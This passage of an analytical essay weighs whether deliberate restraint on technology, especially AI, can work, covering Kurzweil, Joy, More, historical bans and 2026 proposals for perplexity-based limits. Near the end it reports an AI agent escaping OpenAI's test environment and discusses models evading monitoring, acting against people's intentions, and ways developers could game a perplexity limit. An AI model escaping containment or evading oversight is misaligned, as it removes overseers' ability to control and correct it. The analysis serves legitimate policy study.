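The argument assumes that nobody can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. In his 2000 reply, Kurzweil quotes Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how much modern medicine depends on physics, chemistry and computer science. Kurzweil thinks Kaczynski was right that the benefits and risks are entangled but wrong to conclude that people should give up both. This premise doesn't depend on how fast technology has grown. It is also an argument only against broad bans, since Kurzweil himself thinks people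 can separate out some dangerous work and stop it.

**A ban would drive the work underground.** Kurzweil fears that responsible scientists would obey it, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Past growth matters to this argument only because it makes tools cheaper. A small group with cheap equipment might engineer a virus in secret, but it could hardly hide a modern chip factory, which costs billions of dollars.

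This premise also fits badly with Kurzweil's economic theory. He told the committee that competition drives technology through tens of thousands of projects, each with its own economic justification. An illegal laboratory has no lawful customers or investors. His theory therefore implies that a ban would slow the work a great deal, even if it didn't end it.

Kurzweil's remaining argument is moral. He asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that society was canceling bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the same techniques. This is a reason not to stop the research, and it would matter more if stopping were easy.

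### What restraint did he accept?

Besides the guideline against machines that can replicate in a natural environment, Kurzweil suggests banning machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Replicating machines would have to get the instructions from a secure central server, an idea he credits to the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. In the same 2000 reply, he calls for computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

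The 2003 hearing was about a bill to support nanotechnology research. Kurzweil recommended spending a share of the money on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done with 3 to 5 percent of its budgets. Another witness, the political theorist Langdon Winner, proposed panels of ordinary citizens to assess the technology, and NetFuture reports that the House included such panels in its bill.

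In a July 2005 lecture, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006), Kurzweil said that the Asilomar guidelines, safety rules biologists drew up for genetic engineering in 1975, had "worked reasonably well". He also wanted a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop defenses against engineered viruses. These views are incompatible with the belief that no rule can restrain technology. As Kurzweil himself says, he and Joy were arguing about how broad the rules should be.

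Kurzweil's preferred model is the defense against computer viruses. He estimated in 2000 that the damage they did was less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers and networks. Joy had already pointed out that a computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, while a self-replicating organism could do great harm in the physical world. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more strongly to a lethal threat. That is plausible, but defenders against computer viruses have learned from thousands of failures, and a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not allow even one.

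The defensive strategy is weakest for AI. Kurzweil said in the 2005 lecture that a defense has to be more intelligent than the threat, so if a system is more intelligent than people and set on destroying them, "there is really not much you can do about it." His best suggestion was to keep society open and democratic so that AI would absorb good values, but he admitted that this wasn't foolproof.

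### Max More's objections

More, a philosopher who led a group promoting the use of technology to overcome human limits, had replied to Joy within weeks in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He calls relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

More thinks giving up these technologies is unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to lose such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Even narrow safety rules would bind only those willing to follow them. He therefore wants open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they can defend themselves against less careful or less benevolent groups.

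His ethical objection is that people will die because of delay. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he counts aging among the problems to solve. He goes further than Kurzweil and says relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because survival alone is not enough.

More compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He thinks Joy makes relinquishment look like a good bet only by ignoring its drawbacks and its tiny chance of success. Suppose a successful worldwide halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, while a failed attempt would raise it by 5 because only responsible people complied. Trying would then lower the overall risk if the chance of success were above one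 in seven. More puts the chance at practically zero, and even if it were good, the lost benefits would still count against a halt.

None of this depends on computing power growing along a smooth curve. In fact, More remarks that AI seems to move further away with every step forward, which is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's view.

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, agreed with Kurzweil in rejecting relinquishment but disagreed with him about what exponential growth meant. Dertouzos accepted that the number of transistors on a chip had grown exponentially, but said that exponential change did not extend to the people who use the chips. He argued instead that people had been so bad at predicting where technology was going that they shouldn't give up a field because of a forecast.

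### How might Joy answer?

Joy's essay came out before either reply, but it contains answers to several of the objections.

More says that giving up a technology unilaterally amounts to disarmament. Joy's best answer is the American decision not to develop biological weapons, which the United States made because it expected to be safer without them. That reasoning holds when a technology is hard to invent but easy to copy, because terrorists would then depend on the work of better-funded laboratories. It fails if terrorists could invent the technology themselves, and Kurzweil and More both assume that they could, at least eventually. Joy's own warning about small groups makes that assumption hard for him to reject.

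Joy conceded that worldwide agreement would be difficult, but he didn't think the race was beyond anyone's control. The scientists who began the atomic bomb project feared that Hitler would get one first. In 2000, he said, no such enemy was forcing people to continue, and they were driven instead by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know. He thought people could still change course but that nobody was really trying.

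Joy also doubts that defenses would work. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed protecting the natural world with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines. Joy objects that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that people sometimes get autoimmune diseases but couldn't live long without an immune system. He conceded, though, that spreading self-replicating defenders everywhere would look just like the first stage of a stealth attack.

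Joy has no equally good answer about the medical benefits. He accepts that genetic engineering might produce cures and better crops, but he judges that these benefits don't justify the risk of extinction.

### Stones in a stream

One of Kurzweil's remarks comes much closer to saying that restraint never works. The LifeArchitect.ai page *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* quotes him as saying that ethical debates are "like stones in a stream" that the water runs around, and that they haven't delayed any of the technologies for even a week. The page dates the remark to January 2020 and directs it at critics of AI.

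The image matches his 2005 prediction that researchers would find ways around American limits on stem-cell research. That prediction was fairly accurate. President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion in state money for stem-cell research, and in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells.

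But the American policy was a narrow test of restraint. It limited one government's funding and left private and foreign research legal, so researchers could easily work around it. Nobody knows how much sooner some results would have come if American laboratories had received full federal support.

Kurzweil's claim that debates and rules cause no delay also conflicts with his own complaints that regulation and activism slow technology down. He told the House committee in 2003 that biotechnology rules "slow down the innovation process at every step". In a piece for Edge, he objected that a few well-publicized casualties carried more political weight than the millions of people who needed gene therapy and similar advances. He has also blamed activists for delaying golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years.

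### The call for an AI pause in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories didn't pause quickly.

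In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), published in April, Kurzweil explained why he hadn't signed. He found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He also saw a "serious coordination problem", because anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He thought the signers could address their safety concerns in a more tailored way, without holding up work in medicine, education and renewable energy.

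He doesn't mention exponential growth, wars or depressions. He had said the month before that such events never stopped the progression, so he knew that argument and chose to use others.

A coordination problem also differs from an unstoppable trend because an agreement that bound everyone would solve it, at least in principle. The government action the signers wanted as a fallback could have bound rival companies in the same country, though not rival countries. The letter was about training AI models, so laboratories could have followed it while chipmakers kept improving price-performance.

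### How often did the wars come up?

The table covers six texts from 2000 to 2023 in which Kurzweil argues against broad relinquishment or a pause.

| Text | Wars or slumps discussed | Main reasons against a broad halt |
|---|---|---|
| *Promise and Peril*, 2000 | None | Many projects, competition, underground work, lost benefits |
| Letter in the Dertouzos exchange | None | The same |
| House testimony, 2003 | Great Depression, slowdown of the early 2000s | The same, plus totalitarian enforcement |
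| Extropy summit statement, 2004 | None | Many projects, underground work, totalitarian enforcement, weaker defenses |
| Lecture, 2005 | World War II and other wars, dot-com bust | Underground work, totalitarian enforcement, weaker defenses |
| Letter on the AI pause, 2023 | None | Vague criterion, coordination, lost benefits |

Two of the six discuss such shocks, and in neither does Kurzweil offer them as a reason why restraint would fail.

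Kurzweil's testimony comes close to using the claim this way. He repeats his line about repealing capitalism and soon afterwards calls the Great Depression a minor blip in economic growth. But he says of technology only that ordinary economic cycles don't noticeably affect innovation, and that his trends were continuing through the slowdown at the time. When he turns to relinquishment, he refers back to the trend toward smaller parts, not to the Depression.

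In his 2005 lecture, Kurzweil brings the claim and the case against restraint even closer together, but he never connects them. He opens with the fifty million dead of World War II and says that the century's wars did not inhibit progress. Much later he says that relinquishment "basically will not work", because the dangerous technologies are also the beneficial ones. He also says that the wars, if anything, sped technology up, which means that outside events can change the pace.

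The inference that computing's growth was unstoppable because its curve was smooth came mostly from readers and publicists, as in *Machines of Loving Grace* and Stanford's page for Jurvetson's talk. Kurzweil made that inference easy by telling the same audiences that progress had continued through every crisis and that relinquishment wouldn't work.

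## Does surviving accidents show that deliberate restraint would fail?

Even if Kurzweil is right that the wars and the Depression never altered computing's exponential growth, that wouldn't show that deliberate restraint is futile, because nobody in all those years tried to slow computing everywhere. The Depression cut budgets in general, not just those for calculating machines, and the Second World War increased demand for the machines. The bombers that destroyed Zuse's Z3 computer were attacking Berlin and weren't trying to stop German computing. Governments have used export controls against computing in rival countries, but they wanted their own computers to keep improving.

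The record therefore contains no worldwide attempt to slow computing, and it can't show how one would turn out.

Smallpox survived every war, famine and slump for many centuries, a much longer unbroken record than computing's, and a forecaster in 1900 could easily have called it unstoppable. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up a vaccination campaign against it, with support from both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the last natural infection occurred ten years later. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since hardly anyone wanted smallpox and many people want computers. That demand is a reason to expect computing to be harder to stop, but it would be just as good a reason if computing's growth had been uneven.

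Some made-up numbers show how little the record should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone initially thinks a worldwide limit on computing is as likely to work as to fail. If such limits are bound to fail, a smooth curve through the wars was, say, 95 percent likely. If they could work, a smooth curve was still likely, say 80 percent, because a process that a determined effort could stop might easily get through a slump. By Bayes's rule, the person's estimate of the chance that a limit would work falls from 50 percent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent.

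The change is bigger for someone who thinks the wars seriously threatened computing. If a smooth curve was only 40 percent likely in a world where limits could work, the chance that we live in such a world falls to 30 percent. But ENIAC and Colossus suggest that World War II, the biggest of these shocks, helped computing more than it threatened it.

### Would many inventors and substitutes defeat a ban?

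A defender of the inference can reply that computing survived the accidents for reasons that should also help it survive deliberate restraint. People in several countries were working on it separately, and engineers could move to a new type of hardware when the old one reached its limits. If a government banned one design, engineers would try another, and if it closed its own laboratories, foreign ones would carry on.

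This is a good reply, and the trade in illegal drugs supports it. Suppliers have got around decades of deliberate American efforts to stop cocaine and heroin with police, customs officers and soldiers. Between 1990 and 2007, American street prices for both drugs fell by about 80 percent after adjusting for purity and inflation. Fentanyl, which is easier to make and hide, later replaced much of the heroin.

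How far this carries over to computing depends on whether the builders are independent. If a ban has a 90 percent chance of stopping any one builder, the chance of stopping ten independent builders is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With fifty, it is about half a percent. But if all fifty need the same machine from the same supplier, stopping the supplier stops everyone, and the number of builders hardly matters.

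Around 1940 computing was more like the drug trade, with production spread among many makers. Many electrical companies made relays and vacuum tubes, and Zuse could build a computer from such ordinary parts in an apartment. Nobody can build a modern AI chip that way, so the resilience computing had in the 1940s may no longer exist. A chart of price-performance wouldn't show that loss.

### The argument from competition

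Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had a different reason, human competitiveness, for thinking that nobody could stop the technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based the date largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware. He thought nobody could prevent it because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

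The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more general version in 2015, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies can choose their technologies fairly freely in the short run. But when a society turns down a source of wealth or military strength, rivals that accept it tend to gain ground, and they eventually conquer that society, outgrow it or frighten it into copying them. Over a long enough period, the surviving societies look as if technology had determined their choices.

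Japan's rulers, for example, restricted gun-making from the seventeenth century, and the country did little to improve its firearms for about two hundred years. The policy worked while no stronger power was pressuring Japan, but stopped working soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

This argument would hold even if computing advanced unevenly, with ten-year gaps, because rivals would still be afraid to stop. But it predicts that restraint will fail only where rivals can't reach an agreement or can't check that the others are keeping it.

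A simple model shows how much checking they would need. Let g be what a country gains by breaking an agreement unnoticed, L what it loses if the others catch it, and d the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average only if

(1 − d) × g > d × L

which is the same as d < g / (g + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors who catch more than half of all cheats are good enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, they have to catch more than 90 percent.

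A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world permanently will put g so high that no realistic inspection would deter it. A government that expects an uncontrolled AI to harm the winner too will put g much lower, possibly below zero, and might stop with hardly any inspection. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is about the size of g. Vinge assumed that fear would never lower g enough, but he was guessing how governments would act in a situation none had faced.

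Dafoe's mechanism also applies mostly over long periods. A ten-year delay would hardly show over several centuries, but it could matter a great deal to people who want time to make a technology safe. Vinge himself thought that choices mattered even if the outcome was inevitable. He wrote that people were "the initiators" and could set the starting conditions, since small things trigger even the largest avalanche.

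In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever write that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They cite its enormous benefits, competition among a growing number of groups trying to build it, and a yearly fall in the cost of building it, which is closer to Kurzweil's curve. For these reasons, they argue, a halt would require something like worldwide surveillance. Yet they also suggest that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast capability grows each year, with an international agency to inspect them. They evidently thought that slowing AI was feasible even if stopping it wasn't.

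### "Already written"

The startup Mechanize, which wants to automate all human work, goes further. In its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025), it argues that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical limits and economic incentives. Its main evidence is that people who have never met often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, for example, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to make aluminum. If inventions depended on anyone's personal choices, such coincidences should be rare. On this view, a company that declines to automate work leaves another company to do it.

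Simultaneous invention is good evidence that particular inventors are replaceable, as the pioneers of electronic arithmetic probably were around 1940. But Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same aluminium smelting process in 1886, were free to experiment, had customers waiting and weren't breaking any law. Their case shows what can happen when many people have the same incentives. A worldwide restriction would try to change those incentives for everyone at once, and we can't infer from this case whether it would work.

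Inventing something is also different from making it in quantity. Inventing the Hall–Héroult process required a laboratory and a source of electricity. Thousands of engineers understand roughly how an advanced chip works, but only a few companies can manufacture one.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Belief in inevitability can still affect what happens, as expectations about Moore's law did. Dotson's (2015) work on "permissionless innovation" is part of a line of research on the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as unavoidable. If enough people think restraint is hopeless, nobody attempts it, and the lack of restraint then looks like proof that it can't work.

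### Three technologies that people held back

Whether restraint can work is partly a historical question. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. This excludes technologies that people dropped because they were unprofitable.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that technological restraint is more common than people assume. People underestimate it partly because a technology nobody pursued leaves little evidence. Museums have plenty of early computers but no examples of the weapons that governments considered and gave up. A casual list of past technologies therefore makes restraint look rarer than it was.

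The growth of American nuclear power slowed without a ban. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, then cancelled nearly all the reactors they ordered after 1974. Public opposition, stricter safety rules and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added delay and expense. But growth in electricity use had also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates were high, and utilities could burn coal instead. A utility that gave up a reactor because it would lose money wasn't resisting a temptation in AI Impacts' sense, so only part of the slowdown counts as restraint.

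France kept building and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while the United States gets a little under a fifth. The United States could safely fall behind because having more reactors gave France no power over it. The long pause seems to have done lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. The two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, partly because few people had recent experience building one.

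Human reproductive cloning has been possible in principle since Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, though she was the only success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned cloning humans. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys using the same basic method. The biological obstacles can therefore probably be overcome, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

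A private clinic could try to clone a person with little risk of inspection. The ban has probably held because few people want a clone, other fertility treatments are available, and most attempts would probably end in a miscarriage or a sick child. Secrecy is a bigger problem when a technology is more attractive. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, against medical guidelines. Hardly anyone had known of the work beforehand. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

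The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals is the most encouraging example of deliberate restraint. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were excellent refrigerants and spray propellants with a large world market. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The world has since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol covers.

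A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter, and it could also sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The treaty could survive the cheating because the gas ends up in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

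### Where advanced chips fit

| Technology | How valuable? | How easy to hide? | How concentrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | High, but coal and gas did the same job | Very hard | Few reactor makers, one national licensing agency | Very little new building for decades |
| Human reproductive cloning | Low for nearly everyone | Fairly easy | Many clinics could try | No confirmed birth |
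| CFCs | High until substitutes arrived | Factories for some years, the gas hardly at all | A few large chemical companies | About 99 percent phased out |
| Advanced chips | Very high, with no close substitute | Factories very hard, finished chips fairly easy | Extremely concentrated | No worldwide attempt |

Chips look easier to restrict than CFCs did, judging by how few companies the supply depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel well behind. All three print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than $150 million, and ASML delivers only a few dozen a year. The machines' mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that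 AI chips need.

A secret factory would have to obtain these machines, keep them running without ASML's engineers, and hide a very large electricity supply. If the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all agreed to hold back the next generation of chips, the world's best price-performance would probably fall below its trend within a few years. This part of the supply chain has hardly any of the redundancy that kept price-performance improving through earlier shocks.

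The value of chips is a strong reason to think deliberate restraint would fail. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell something else, but no other product does what an advanced chip does. The governments that could impose a limit also benefit most from having the industry, and their armed forces want the chips.

Restrictions on lithography machines would also become less effective the longer they were used. China already has a large state-backed program to make its own machines, and a worldwide limit that left China out would make that program more valuable. Chips that have already left the factory are also hard to control because they are small enough to smuggle. Chip production is still unusually easy to restrict technically, but the political obstacles are much greater than for any of the three historical cases. A smooth growth curve is not evidence about the technical or political difficulty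 of restraint.

### Slower chips need not mean slower AI

Even a successful limit on new chips would leave the existing ones running, and those are equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each.

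An H100 chip can sustain perhaps 4 × 10^14 calculations a second when training a model. Ten thousand of them, one in every 2,000 of the world's stock, would do 10^26 calculations in about 290 days. Renting them at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $190 million. If chip factories stopped production tomorrow, developers could keep training models on this scale for years.

Software would keep improving too. If hardware stopped improving and everything else kept its pace, the price of reaching a given benchmark score would still fall by a factor of three to seven a year, instead of five to ten. Other progress would probably slow a little, though, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

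Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a similar problem for regulators. Most planned rules for advanced AI were based on the assumption that better models would come from ever larger training runs. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A regulator who watches only the size of training runs could miss much of the progress.

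A limit could also apply to AI and leave hardware alone, as the 2023 call for a pause would have done. But cheaper chips would make such a limit harder to enforce. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, repeating the $190 million training run will cost about $86 million in two years and $26 million in five, before counting any improvement in algorithms. As the price falls, more companies and governments will be able to afford such a run, and an agreement would have to cover them too.

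This seems to be the best argument from the curve against restraint. It depends on the curve being steep, and would be just as strong if every war and depression had caused a dip. It is also a reason to act early, while few groups can afford to compete.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed in 2026

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who had called stopping superintelligence difficult, proposed limits on it. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a narrower proposal (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor what their models do.

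In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for continuing to build AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

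Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If L is the average of −ln(probability), known as the loss, then

perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a set value. The measurement comes after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks.

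Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index:

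| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks evading the limit this way would cost almost nothing. He also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

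Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree about which measures to use, but neither thinks that limits are futile.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. It could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler ones might require experts to read the training code and data.

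Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, which is progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Researchers could keep finding better training methods during that time. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit because the time gained is valuable and the limit can be lifted gradually, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on training methods.

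No group of developers has yet tried an agreed limit of this kind, though two companies have paused on their own. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

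These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company in a close race can risk even a brief pause. They are weak evidence about longer pauses, because six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and a company that expected to lose its whole lead might choose differently.

A longer pause would require companies to trust what their rivals report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

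An early trial shows the difficulty. The evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Rivals would therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. Two American companies that both trust METR might accept that, but it is harder to imagine the American and Chinese governments accepting the same evaluator.
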